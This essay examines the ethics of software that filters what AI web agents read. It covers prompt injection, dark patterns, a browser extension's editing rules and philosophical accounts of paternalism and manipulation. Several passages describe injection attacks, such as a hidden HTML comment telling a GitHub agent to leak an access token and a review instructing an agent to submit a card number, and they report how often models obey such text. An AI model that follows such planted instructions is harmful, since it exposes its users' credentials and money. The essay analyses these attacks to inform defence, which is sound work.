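# The ethics of editing what an AI agent perceives

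## What stands between a web page and an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that reads content and takes actions, such as clicking or buying, to carry out a task for a user. When the agent works on a web page, its observation is the text or image that reaches the model, and other software always helps produce it. Much of that software only converts the page into a form the model can take in. Some also deletes advertisements, blanks out a card number or puts a warning beside an unexpected charge. Any software that changes content between its source and the observation is a filter, whoever runs it.

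Ad blockers and spam filters have edited what people read for decades. A person can usually turn the blocker off and look, but an agent reasons from whatever it receives, and its user may see only the result, such as a finished booking. It is therefore important to decide when such editing is legitimate and who writes its rules. The user, the vendor (the company that supplies the agent or the filter) and the site (the publisher, shop or platform whose content the agent reads) all have a claim to write them. Many pages also carry the words of third-party speakers, such as reviewers and commenters, who control neither the page nor the agent.

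### How a page becomes an observation

A site's server sends HTML, the code that describes a page. The browser turns this code into a tree of elements (the document object model, or DOM), runs scripts that may change the tree, and paints the result on a screen. People see only the painted result, but agents can work from any of these stages. Kulikowski and More's *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's guide for web developers, lists three main ways agents view a page: the code, a screenshot and the accessibility tree.

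The accessibility tree is a summary of the page that browsers build for screen readers and other assistive technology. It records the role, name and state of each button, link and field, and drops the styling. *TimeWarp* (2026), an evaluation of web agents, prints one page in all three forms. A heading that needs a tag and several attributes in HTML takes one short line in the tree. Screenshots keep details that the tree drops, such as colour and size, but they are slower and more expensive to analyse. Developers can also convert the page into plain text or into Markdown, which marks headings and links with a few symbols. Some products combine these views. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, a security analysis of Anthropic's browser agent, lists separate tools for fetching the accessibility tree, extracting the raw text and taking a screenshot.

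Even a developer who wants only to convert a page, not to protect anyone, has to decide what to leave out. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models, since superseded, on 330 office tasks such as filling in forms and sorting lists. GPT-5.1's input averaged 6,720 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per step with the accessibility tree and 56,653 with HTML. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.1 completed 55.8% of tasks with the tree and 73.3% with HTML, while the much smaller gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6%. The stronger models seem to have used layout details in the HTML, such as which element sat on top of another. The weaker one more often tried to act on elements that did not exist. No single conversion suited every model, which makes it hard to call any one version the unedited page.

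The code also contains a lot of text that the browser never displays, such as HTML comments, page descriptions for search engines, alternative text for images, and Unicode characters with no visible shape. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) explains that an agent that reads the DOM or the accessibility tree may consider a button far below the visible part of the page, while an agent working from screenshots would have to scroll first.

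In July 2026 someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project on GitHub, the code-hosting platform. The raw text, which the project's AI agents receive, also contained an instruction in an HTML comment for the agent that sorts duplicate reports to copy an access token to a place from which it could leak. Nakibly and Babo (2026), who found the comment, observe in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the maintainer and the agent "read two different documents". An agent can also miss what is obvious to anyone looking at the screen. If it reads only code, it may not realise that styling and scripts have turned a plain box into a button.

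### Who can edit along the way

The site is the first editor because it writes the page, and it may write one version for people and another for machines. But the site is seldom the only author. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, crawled the landing pages of 1,270 popular websites and traced who had created or changed each element. Third parties, such as advertisers and suppliers of embedded services, accounted for 22.7% of elements on the average page. Browsers' ordinary records attribute only 10% to them, because anything an outside script writes into a page is recorded as the site's own. Outside scripts had also modified the site's own elements on about two thirds of the pages.

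The next layer is the delivery network, the chain of servers that carries pages to visitors on a site's behalf. Cloudflare's *Markdown for Agents* describes a service that a site can switch on and an agent can then request. The network converts each requested page to Markdown. It drops scripts, along with headers, footers and navigation that visitors can read, but keeps the page description and JSON-LD (structured data about the page), which visitors do not see. In announcing the service, Cloudflare gave the example of a blog post that shrank from 16,180 tokens to 3,150. Cloudflare is editing for both the site, which opted in, and the agent's operator, who pays for fewer tokens. If a site has stated no policy, Cloudflare also adds a default notice to the converted page that permits use for AI training, search and agents.

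Then the page reaches a browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which Chrome withholds from the model any embedded frame from a source unrelated to the task. Its illustration shows a person looking at a page with banner ads and an agent looking at the same page without them. Google makes both the browser and the agent, and it presents the measure as protection for the user. Iqbal points out that an ad written directly into the main page by a script still passes the check, because it carries the site's own address. A browser extension can also edit the page at this stage, for whoever installs it.

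The vendor's software acts last. It chooses the form of the observation and may scan the content before the model reads it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes classifiers that check each page for attacks and, when they find a likely one, warn the model to treat the content with suspicion. Employers can also limit what the agent sees. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* explains that an organisation's administrators may restrict the agent to a list of approved sites, so that an employee's agent never sees the rest of the web.

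### Prompt injection and dark patterns

Much filtering targets two kinds of content. One is prompt injection, which is text placed in content so that an agent follows it as an instruction against its user's wishes. It works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page in one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey. Iqbal describes an agent that falls for it as a confused deputy, a long-standing computer security term for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. An agent that reads an injected paragraph in a hotel review while logged in to the user's accounts could perhaps be tricked into sending money. The usual defences of websites do not help, since they look for malicious code and the paragraph contains none.

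Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers, and confirmed about 15,400 injections. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. In the web crawl, 80.6% came from the site itself and 1.8% from comments and similar posts by users. The count is broad and includes notices that prohibit AI systems from using a site's content, which many publishers would regard as ordinary site rules.

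Smaller models followed these injections up to 8% of the time when the page arrived as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure, presumably because the structure showed that the instruction came from, say, a comment.

Nakibly and Babo likewise found that most hidden text was not hostile. Of 2,281 hidden passages aimed at AI in GitHub discussions, 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, and two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents. A filter that deletes all hidden text will therefore stop the attacks but also delete many messages that were not meant as attacks. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models. One small model carried out 19% of them, but no model carried out any after the HTML comments were removed.

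A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people, or agents, into choices they did not intend. The designer Harry Brignull began cataloguing these designs in 2010, and in a 2019 study of 11,000 shopping sites, Mathur and colleagues sorted them into categories. Some create urgency with a countdown or suggest scarcity with "Only 3 left". Others tick a box in advance, slip an extra item into the basket, or word the refusal so that refusing feels shameful. Unlike injections, dark patterns don't rely on an agent mistaking data for instructions. They put pressure on whoever is choosing, and most were designed with human shoppers in mind. They are also harder to identify than injections because the same design can be honest and useful, as when a countdown shows a real deadline.

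### Six ways to edit a page

PixieBrix's *Agent Browser Shield* is a free browser extension that alters web pages before an agent reads them. It was in alpha release as of June 2026. PixieBrix says it is meant to save tokens, keep private data and injections away from the model, and improve accuracy by blocking dark patterns and distractions. PixieBrix's *Rules reference* lists 28 rules, 26 of which are on by default. The rules use six operations, and the ethical objections to one operation often do not apply to another.

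The bluntest method is to remove content. PixieBrix's *Agent Browser Shield* extension removes advertisements, sponsored search results, cookie banners and HTML comments. It also hides countdown timers after checking for a second and a half that the number is falling. This check confirms that the clock is running, but not that the offer will end when it reaches zero. The extension's accompanying instructions tell agents to treat removed content as though it were not there, and not to report it as missing.

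Masking replaces content with a placeholder. The extension masks card numbers, using a standard checksum to tell them from other long numbers, and it masks the text of user reviews but leaves the average star rating visible. The agent at least knows that something is missing, because the placeholder is a button whose label describes the hidden content. The same instructions tell the agent to leave the button alone unless the user explicitly asks for that content, which users are unlikely to do if they don't know the reviews are hidden.

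Rewriting changes the words but keeps the function. A decline button that reads "No, I'd rather pay full price" becomes "No thanks" and still declines when the agent clicks it. The same rule also covers "Downgrade to basic". That label may be meant to make a customer feel bad about leaving, but it also describes what the button does, and replacing it with "No thanks" removes that description.

Resetting changes the state of the form rather than its wording. On checkout pages, the extension unticks every box the site ticked in advance, so insurance, gift wrap and marketing emails all start unselected. The agent must then tick the options it wants and any terms the site requires. If the agent submits the form without ticking anything, the order will differ from the one the site had prepared.

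Annotating leaves the original in place and adds a label. The extension labels basket items that look like unrequested extras, such as warranties, donations and driver tips, as likely add-ons. The agent decides what to do about them.

Inserting adds material that doesn't correspond to anything on the page. On 15 well-known sites, including Amazon and Wikipedia, the extension adds a note that people can't see, explaining how to search by editing the web address.

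Each of these rules can be switched on or off separately, but someone other than the user may choose the settings. PixieBrix's *Install* explains how a company that runs agents can build the extension with its own defaults. When every session starts in a fresh browser with no saved preferences, those defaults in practice determine which rules apply.

### A hotel booking, before and after

Booking a hotel is a common example in this field. Slides hosted by W3C (2026), the web's main standards body, use "find and book the cheapest hotel" as an example of a request that breaks down into more than 50 smaller ones, and *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) refers to an earlier experiment that ran agents on a mock travel site. Hotel booking also brings most of the disputed kinds of content onto one page.

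Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for two nights for no more than €300. The agent finds a room at €285 and opens the booking page. A cookie banner covers part of the page, and a countdown shows nine minutes and forty seconds left to book at this price. Travel insurance at €22 is already ticked, which brings the total to €307. A sponsored listing offers a room at a nearby hotel for €240. Below are twelve reviews. Eleven are from real guests, one of whom complains of building work that starts at six every morning. The twelfth contains a prompt injection, an instruction that any AI assistant must confirm the traveller's card number on another website before completing the booking.

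| On the page | What an agent reads without a filter | What it reads with Agent Browser Shield's default rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie banner | The banner and its buttons | Nothing; the extension removes the banner without answering it |
| Countdown | The time remaining | Nothing |
| Insurance, €22 | A ticked box and a total of €307 | An unticked box and a total of €285, with a warning label if the insurance appears as an item in the basket |
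| Sponsored listing, €240 | The other hotel and its price | Nothing |
| Eleven guests' reviews | The full text, including the complaint about building work | A placeholder, and the average star rating |
| Review with the injection | The instruction about the card number | A placeholder |

The right-hand column holds only if the site is built in a way the rules recognize. The review rule works on a few named shops and on sites that label their reviews in a standard format, the insurance rule checks the web address for words such as "checkout", and the advertising rule relies largely on lists of known advertisers. On a hotel site built differently, some of this content would reach the agent unchanged.

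Where the rules work, the filtered agent stays within the budget without having to notice the insurance, and it never sees the false demand for a card number. But it also books a room above a building site when a cheaper one was available next door, and it cannot tell the user about either. The unfiltered agent sees all of this, so it could do better than the filtered agent or much worse.

The user wants a good room for under €300 and would probably want the injection removed, but might have wanted to know about the building work. The agent's vendor will be blamed if a card number leaks and pays for every token the model reads, so it has reasons to cut text both for the user's sake and for its own. The maker of the filter, if that is a different company, has a product to sell. The site's owner may say that the countdown is genuine, that the insurance is worth having and that the sponsored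 listing pays for the page. The eleven guests wrote for future travellers, and the filter removed what they wrote because of a twelfth person they have never met. The agent itself perhaps has a stake too, if a language model can have an interest in not being misled, which is unsettled. They cannot all have the page they want the agent to see, which raises the question of whose values should set the rules.

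## Paternalism, nudging and manipulation when a machine does the reading

Philosophers have long debated when one person may edit what another learns, and three of their terms are relevant to filters. Epistemic paternalism is interfering with someone's inquiry without consulting them, in order to improve their beliefs. A nudge shifts people's choices by changing how the options are presented. Manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's own judgement. These terms were developed in discussions of people who read, believe and choose for themselves. When an agent books a hotel, it does the reading and much of the choosing while the user pays, so it is not obvious that any of the terms still applies.

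### Keeping evidence from jurors

Alvin Goldman opened the discussion of epistemic paternalism in a 1991 paper on the control of communication. Most philosophers accept that a person should base her beliefs on all the evidence she has. Goldman argued that someone who controls the evidence another person will use need not always hand all of it over, even when doing so takes little effort. His main example was the American jury trial, where judges may keep a defendant's past crimes from the jurors because jurors are likely to give them too much weight. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, quotes Goldman's explanation that such rules protect jurors from their own "folly", much as parents put dangerous toys out of reach.

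Goldman judged the practice by its results. He was a veritist, meaning he thought that all that matters from a purely epistemic point of view is having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. If jurors who hear less reach the right verdict more often, withholding information has improved their inquiry. But he thought the controller, the person who decides what to withhold, had to be an expert. *Epistemic Paternalism* (Bernal and Axtell, 2020) reports that he also thought it mattered how powerful the controller was, how far the control reached and what rights citizens had.

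The jury is an unusually favourable case for withholding information. Pritchard notes, as Goldman did, that the main beneficiary is the defendant, so part of the justification is unrelated to the jurors' own good. Bernal and Axtell observe that people who become jurors accept that the court will withhold some information. The question jurors must answer, whether the defendant is guilty, is also set before anyone withholds anything. Courts have a milder option, which is to tell jurors to disregard what they have heard. Most lawyers believe this cannot work, although Sklansky (2015) calls that belief a myth.

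### Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions and his defence

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, gave the idea a book-length defence. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, sets out his definition, under which a practice is epistemically paternalistic if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Interference:** it interferes with someone's freedom to conduct an inquiry in whatever way they see fit.
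- **Non-consultation:** whoever interferes does not consult them about it.
- **Improvement:** the purpose is to make them epistemically better off.

Interference can be paternalistic even if the person doesn't mind it. A juror might have welcomed the rule, but the judge did not ask. Interference that leaves someone worse informed is probably unjustified, but it is still paternalistic as long as the aim was to help.

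Ahlstrom-Vij starts from the claim that people are prone to bias and also overrate their own reasoning. We can see why other people should take advice or rely on aids to reasoning, but we tend not to see why we should do so ourselves. Merely offering such aids is therefore unlikely to be enough. Croce gives the example of a health department that requires doctors to use statistical prediction models because doctors overestimate their own clinical judgement.

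Ahlstrom-Vij still regards an interference as justified only if it passes two tests. Under the burden-of-proof condition, those who interfere must be able to show that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit, compared with the alternatives. Under the alignment condition, any reasons that are not about knowledge, such as health or justice, must either favour interfering too or have no bearing on it. One attraction of the alignment condition is that people need to know only which way each reason points, without working out how much true belief is worth in money or freedom.

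On the hotel page, removing the prompt injection passes both tests, since no traveller gains from an instruction to hand over her card number, and reasons of privacy and money also support removing it. Masking all the reviews probably fails the burden-of-proof condition, because a light sleeper loses the warning about building work at six in the morning. Removing the sponsored listing is hard to justify under either test, because the traveller would not see a room that is €45 cheaper and the site would lose the advertising income.

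### Objections to epistemic paternalism

Emma Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, asks why anyone should want to improve other people's beliefs. If the reason is that true beliefs make people's lives go better, then epistemic paternalism is only a branch of ordinary paternalism, and people are sometimes better off not knowing. Telling patients about a drug's side effects can cause those side effects. Exaggerating the dangers of illegal drugs might keep some people from trying them. Someone who interferes for the sake of wellbeing cannot rule out such lies in principle.

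The other answer is that true beliefs are worth having in themselves, even if they do a person no good. Bullock thinks this is too weak a reason to override personal sovereignty, which is competent adults' claim to decide matters that mainly concern them. She imagines someone playing physics lectures to a sleeping person, who absorbs some quantum mechanics that has no bearing on her life. The sleeper could fairly complain, even if she had wanted to learn the subject.

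Bullock also argues that the alignment condition is too strict, because sovereignty always provides some reason against interfering. In her example, a pregnant woman named Daphne has decided she no longer wants the result of a genetic test. Her doctor knows that the result is good and that she is worrying for nothing. Telling her would override her wishes, but Bullock thinks the benefits most likely outweigh the harm. If so, the paternalist has to weigh reasons against each other after all. According to Croce, Pritchard offers paternalists some help with this weighing by suggesting that a small loss of autonomy today may leave a person with more of it later.

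A vendor would most naturally defend a filter by appealing to wellbeing. Few travellers care whether their beliefs about countdown timers are true, but they do want a good room at a fair price. This argument runs into Bullock's problem, because an invented "last room" notice might also serve a traveller well if she tends to dither and lose good rooms. To rule that out, the vendor needs a further principle, such as a right not to be lied to, and that principle may also count against some of what the filter already does.

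Another difficulty is that the person interfering may not know enough about what the other person needs. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, accepts the jury case but doubts that the practice should spread much further, because people's interests change as they learn. He describes a well-read visitor to a library who overhears someone looking for books on the Vietnam War and, to help her, hides an unreliable one. She may turn out to be interested in a related subject for which that book is a good starting point, and the visitor could have found that out by asking.

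Croce makes a related point, that an expert can know a subject perfectly and still fail to help someone with it. He imagines a great mathematician who tells a student to work through a solved problem for himself, then forgets she said so and blurts out the answer a week later. Similarly, a security team may know a great deal about injections but have no idea whether this traveller sleeps through drilling.

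Clinton Castro, Adam Pham and Alan Rubel are more favourable to interference. Their chapter in Bernal and Axtell's collection concerns Facebook's efforts against false news. In April 2019 Facebook announced Click-Gap, which compared the traffic a website received from Facebook with its traffic from the rest of the internet. If the gap was large, Facebook ranked the site's posts lower in users' feeds, whether or not users wanted this. They regard the policy as paternalistic but permissible, because users could still follow and post what they had before, and because most people want accurate beliefs and would presumably stand by what they came to believe after seeing less misinformation. They think many policies like it should be a permanent part of online media.

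Much of this defence depends on the measure being mild. Users can still reach a lower-ranked post by scrolling far enough, but an agent cannot reach a sponsored listing that Agent Browser Shield has removed. The masked reviews are closer to Click-Gap, because the agent could press the button that reveals them, although its user will seldom ask it to.

### Nudges and defaults

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) defines a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture, the way a choice is laid out, that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. In the standard example, an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out, and more of them end up in the plan than if they had to sign up.

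For a person looking at the checkout page, the pre-ticked insurance works the same way, except that it serves the seller. Unticking it in advance is also a nudge. Sunstein concludes from cases like this that objecting to nudges in general is pointless, since every form needs a default. He accepts that particular nudges can be wrong, for example when officials use them to entrench a government.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, doubts that nudges are inevitable in any interesting sense. An employer could make staff answer yes or no before they continue, which takes time but leaves no default. Many choices also come out much the same whatever the wording. And even if every choice has some layout, it doesn't follow that anyone has to design it to produce a particular result. Koralus draws a comparison with old cities, many of which grew without a planner.

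A filter vendor must choose whether to give the agent a page's code, its accessibility tree or a screenshot, and the choice will affect what the agent does. Sunstein is right that some influence is unavoidable. But the vendor can choose a format without trying to influence what the agent buys. Dropping a button's colour because the accessibility tree has no place for it is different from dropping a hotel because it paid for its position, even though both may change the booking.

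Koralus is more worried about scale. If millions of people rely on AI systems to frame their decisions, whoever sets the frames could shape what a whole society thinks without anyone noticing. He prefers systems that ask people questions and help them reach their own judgements. In the hotel example, the agent might ask the traveller whether she minds noise. Answering would take a little of her time, and many people use an agent precisely to avoid such questions.

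### Two accounts of manipulation

Definitions of manipulation vary by field. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, compares its use in medicine, politics and law, and finds that each involves influencing someone's decision through deception or trickery. Two philosophical accounts are more exact, but they differ on whether the influence has to be hidden.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation influences a person's decision covertly, usually by exploiting a weakness in how she makes decisions. Persuasion gives her reasons to consider, and coercion leaves her without an acceptable alternative, but in both cases she can tell what is happening. Digital technology especially worries them because people stop noticing the tools they use every day.

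In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle first set out the view that to manipulate someone is to try to move her beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals, as the manipulator understands them. On this view, beliefs should be true, desires should fit what a person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. A salesman who stirs up a fear he knows to be groundless is manipulating his customer, but a colleague who sincerely shares the fear is not, though he may be careless. Manipulation doesn't have to be secret, since the victim of a guilt trip often knows what is going on and gives in anyway.

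The accounts differ on a decline button that reads "No, I'd rather pay full price". Most adults can see what it is for. On Noggle's account, it is manipulative if the site is trying to make customers feel foolish about a sensible choice. For Susser and colleagues, it is manipulative only if it works in some way that customers do not notice. The accounts also differ on a vendor who unticks the insurance without telling anyone. Susser and colleagues would find this at least suspect because the influence is hidden, although it does not obviously exploit a weakness. Noggle would not count it as manipulation, provided the vendor is trying to get the traveller to make the choice they have most reason to make.

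### Who is steered when the agent reads

Editing a page changes what the agent does, and the effect reaches the user later, as a belief or as a charge on her card. If the agent only reports on hotels, an edit can give her a false belief about them. But an edit can also add insurance to her bill when the agent books the room and forwards the confirmation, and she may never form any opinion about the insurance.

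A filter is a clear case of epistemic paternalism only when its maker is trying to improve what the user believes. If the agent only acts on the user's behalf, the vendor is protecting her money or privacy, which is ordinary paternalism. Bullock's suspicion that there is no distinct epistemic kind worth defending seems stronger here than when courts withhold evidence from jurors.

Suppose the traveller reads about Agent Browser Shield and installs it herself. This is not paternalism, because nobody imposed the filter on her. She has bound herself, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. But Ulysses still heard the song himself, though his crew had wax in their ears. The traveller's filter hides text from her agent, and she isn't reading the pages herself. She knows that the filter masks reviews, but not that it has masked a complaint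 about drilling.

Agreeing to the rule seems to be enough for jurors, who know the question they have to answer and can look up whatever they like after the trial. Simpson's argument is a reason to doubt that it is enough for the traveller, who chose her rules before she knew what she would want to find out. Her consent is most convincing for content she is very unlikely to want later, such as the injection, and less so for reviews, whose value depends on the trip. Her consent is also less convincing if she chose little of the filtering herself. Someone who accepts 26 default rules with one click has mostly accepted PixieBrix's judgement, and an employee whose company installs the extension has not bound herself to anything.

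**The vendor filters silently for the traveller's benefit.** Suppose the agent's vendor makes the same edits without telling the traveller. This limits how she can gather information through her agent, and the vendor has not asked her. A clause deep in the terms of service would hardly count as asking. If the aim is to leave her better informed, the edits meet all of Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions for paternalism. Shorter pages also save the vendor money, but an interference with additional motives, which Bullock calls mixed, is still paternalistic. If saving money were the only motive, the edits would be cost-cutting that disadvantages the traveller rather than paternalism.

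Having a machine as the reader changes whose mistakes the editing guards against. Goldman's judge protects jurors from their own mistakes, whereas a vendor who deletes an injection protects the traveller from the agent's, because the agent might obey a paragraph that she would have dismissed. The deletion implies no doubt about her judgement. It is more like repairing a fault in a product than hiding a library book, so "paternalism" seems the wrong word for it.

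A vendor that hides a sponsored hotel from the agent because the traveller would be better off ignoring it is being paternalistic in the ordinary sense. The agent could have passed the offer on, and she could have weighed it herself, but the vendor decided what she ought to care about. It therefore helps to ask whether the vendor is trying to prevent the agent's mistake or the traveller's. Preventing the agent's mistake can still harm the traveller. For example, masking twelve reviews to stop one injection also deprives her of eleven honest opinions.

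**The site's owner edits for gain.** Finally, suppose the hotel's site recognises the agent and sends it a version of the page without the complaint about building work. Serving different versions of a page to machines and people at the same address is called cloaking. This is not paternalism, because the owner is not trying to help the traveller. If the agent then reports that guests were happy, the traveller believes something false, as the owner intended, and cannot see how it happened, so it is wrong on both accounts of manipulation.

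If the agent books without reporting anything, it is less clear whether the owner has manipulated the traveller. She has no belief about the reviews to corrupt, although she may wrongly assume that her agent saw what other guests had written. On Noggle's account, that assumption is her only faulty attitude. The hidden-influence account fits the case slightly better, because the owner has covertly interfered with how her decisions are made, but the owner did so by exploiting a weakness in the agent rather than in her.

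One could say instead that the owner manipulated the agent. If a belief is whatever internal state guides behaviour in the right way, the agent has beliefs and the owner has made some of them false. Someone who thinks only conscious beings have beliefs will say the owner tampered with a tool. The traveller's complaint does not depend on who is right. We don't need to decide whether scales have beliefs to see that a shopkeeper who sets his to read heavy cheats the customer.

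Of the three concepts, nudging is the hardest to apply when an AI agent reads the page instead of a person. A pre-ticked box works on people through inertia and inattention, and only experiments can show whether agents respond to it in the same way. The bigger problem is that a nudge must be easy to avoid. A person at the checkout can untick the box that adds insurance, but a user whose agent handles the checkout, and who sees only the confirmation email, never had that chance. For her, the box is closer to a charge she didn't agree to than to a nudge.

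### Whether the agent itself can be wronged

On the instrument view, the agent is only a means by which these parties affect each other. A filter's maker no more deceives a language model than an engineer who removes hiss from a microphone's signal deceives the microphone, because neither device can be made worse off. People who hold this view can still object strongly to a filter. They will say that the only ones with a complaint in the hotel case are people or businesses: the traveller, the guests who wrote reviews and the site's owner. They may add that talk of wronging the agent draws attention away from the companies that built it.

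Others reply that nobody knows whether this is true of language models. There is no agreed test for whether a system has experiences or interests, and models, unlike microphones, can describe goals and preferences. The argument from uncertainty is that if there is a real chance that a system has interests, and some kinds of honesty towards it have only minor drawbacks, then it is reasonable to be honest with it in those ways. Accepting this argument does not require believing that agents are conscious.

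Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* (2025) gives a practical reason for developers to be honest with AI systems. People may one day want to make deals with systems whose goals differ from their own, for instance by offering a system something in return for revealing that its goals are not what its developers intended. Such a deal works only if the system has grounds to believe the offer, and developers who lie to their models whenever it suits them will find it hard to be believed. Finnveden does not want developers to give up deception altogether, since many safety tests rely on invented situations. He suggests that they reserve a particular phrase for statements they guarantee to be true, and never use it in a test. This part of his argument would apply even to a system that had goals but no feelings.

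Anthropic takes a similar line in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and conduct it hopes its model Claude will have. The company says it is deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status and cares about being honest with Claude. It also says it has to balance honesty against other needs, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios, and that it hopes at least to help Claude trust it when it counts. This describes how a developer intends to treat its own model, and it does not settle what the maker of a browser extension owes to whichever model reads the page.

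Even if such makers owe agents some honesty, most filtering would be acceptable, because leaving something out is usually not lying. Dropping an advertisement makes no claim about it, and a placeholder is more open because it shows the agent that something is missing. Rewriting comes closest to a lie, because the agent receives "No thanks" as though the site had written it. The traveller has a stronger complaint than the agent, since an agent that follows Agent Browser Shield's instructions to keep quiet about removed content may know more about the editing than she does.

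One reply from defenders of the instrument view is that the argument from uncertainty proves too much, since nobody can be completely certain that a spam filter has no interests either. The usual response is that the chance of having interests varies between systems and is higher for a model that can reason about its own situation. That is plausible, but nobody has a good way to estimate the chance, so it is hard to say how much honesty it would justify.

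A better answer is that even an agent with interests may have little at stake in an edited hotel page. The injection is an attempt to deceive the agent, so removing it is, if anything, a kindness. At most, the agent could object to being lied to. It could not easily complain of paternalism, because sovereignty, as Bullock describes it, covers decisions that mainly affect the person who makes them, and the choice of hotel mainly affects the traveller.

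In most cases the maker of a filter can do the same thing whichever view is right. A note telling the agent that someone has edited the page takes only a few tokens, and the traveller has her own reason to want it, because an agent that knows about a gap can mention it to her. The agent's claim would matter separately only if being open with the agent put the user at risk, for example by exposing it to an injection that it might obey. In that case protecting the traveller's card number should come first, because she certainly has an interest in keeping it safe, while the agent may have no interest in knowing what was removed.

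## The case for the user's values

An agent that books a hotel works for the traveller, so the simplest view is that her values should set the filter's rules. On this view, a filter may remove or change only what she would want gone, and neither the vendor's costs nor the site's revenue is a reason to edit what her agent reads. Defenders of this view include philosophers, legal scholars and designers of web standards. Most worry more about agents that serve someone else than about badly made filters.

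### Representatives and go-betweens

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish a representative, who acts for one party, as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who moves between several, as a matchmaker does. Intermediaries also differ in whose interests they advance and in how much they shape the dealings between parties. Kapoor and colleagues describe today's large platforms as go-betweens that serve their own interests and largely determine what buyers and sellers can do with each other. They expect the same companies, or rivals hoping to replace them, to control the first successful agents, which they call platform agents.

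One danger they describe closely resembles filtering. A platform agent that browses for someone would control both what information she gets and how it is presented. They call this "pervasive editorializing" and think it would very likely change her beliefs and desires over time. She would also check less for herself, which would make it easier for the company to favour its own products or those of sellers that pay it.

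The alternative is an agent advocate, which the user controls and which acts only in her interests. It could run on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where she could see what it was doing. An advocate would edit too, for example by extracting what she wants from a platform and showing it to her without the targeted advertising. Kapoor and colleagues therefore don't object to an agent removing an advertisement before the user sees it, as long as it does so for her sake. They treat the two kinds of agent as ends of a continuum and want developers to move as far towards advocates as safety allows.

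Agent Browser Shield is part of an advocate when a traveller installs it and adjusts its settings. The same 28 rules would be part of a platform agent if a travel company that sells its own rooms chose the settings.

### A delegate with no claim of its own

A loyal agent is of little use if sites can simply turn it away. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, propose three principles for how platforms and agents should treat each other:

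- Delegation: a user who is entitled to content or a service should be allowed to delegate that access to a properly authenticated agent acting for her, and there should be a strong presumption against blocking it.
- Transparency: platforms should have to disclose what access they allow agents, what they block and on what grounds. Agents should have to identify themselves and whoever authorised them.
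- Proportional restriction: "Platform restrictions on agent access must be proportional to concrete risks."

A restriction is proportional if it helps achieve its aim, no milder measure would do so, and its drawbacks do not outweigh its benefits. A risk is concrete if there is evidence for it from real incidents or safety tests. Preventing fraud or server overload can justify a restriction, but protecting a company from competitors probably cannot. If a site allows anonymous visitors, Pattison and colleagues would let the agent show that someone has authorised it without naming that person.

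The delegation principle rests on the idea that a delegate is only a means for someone to use an entitlement she already has. If the traveller is entitled to look at the hotel's booking page, an agent she authorises needs no entitlement of its own. Pattison and colleagues compare the delegate to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot make them. Anyone who blocks the surrogate blocks the patient's own authority. In the same way, a site that blocks the agent blocks the traveller, so it needs a reason that would justify blocking her.

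Pattison and colleagues argue that giving a password to an agent differs from lending it to a friend, which a site can forbid. The friend may get something he would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas the agent gains nothing for itself and would never have been a customer. They think the agent is more like a browser, and that a site should not make access depend on which browser the user chooses. The comparison also limits what the agent may do. If it collects training data for its vendor while booking the room, it has gone beyond what the user authorised and is no longer protected by her entitlement.

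The reply is less convincing when applied to the company behind the agent, which may charge a fee or compete with the site for the same customers. American courts also have not settled whether the user's permission is enough without the site's, a question at issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

The three principles concern access, and a filter changes what the agent reads once it has access. Pattison and colleagues connect the two when they discuss advertising. They point out that the law already lets people use ad blockers and screen readers, and so lets them decide how a page reaches them. If so, the traveller may have her agent's copy of the page edited much as she would edit her own, and the site cannot insist that her agent read the page exactly as published. That right does not determine what the maker of a filter should remove on her behalf.

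### The older web tradition

W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2026) sets out a long-standing rule that puts the needs of users first, followed by those of page authors, browser makers and specification writers, with theoretical purity last. If the same order applied to filters, the traveller would come before the hotel, and the hotel before the filter's maker. A maker that removed the hotel's text only to save itself tokens would be wrongly putting its own interests ahead of the hotel's. W3C adds that the order is not absolute, since the ease of writing pages, for instance, affects what reaches users at all.

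W3C wrote this ordering for people who design web features, so applying it to AI agents is an extension. The same is true of Nottingham's *The Internet is for End Users* (2020), which gives the Internet Architecture Board's guidance to the IETF, the body that develops the internet's technical standards. Nottingham argues that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties, such as network operators or content owners. He defines end users as human beings but allows that they may be "represented by software". His example is a program running in the background, but the phrase also fits an agent booking a room.

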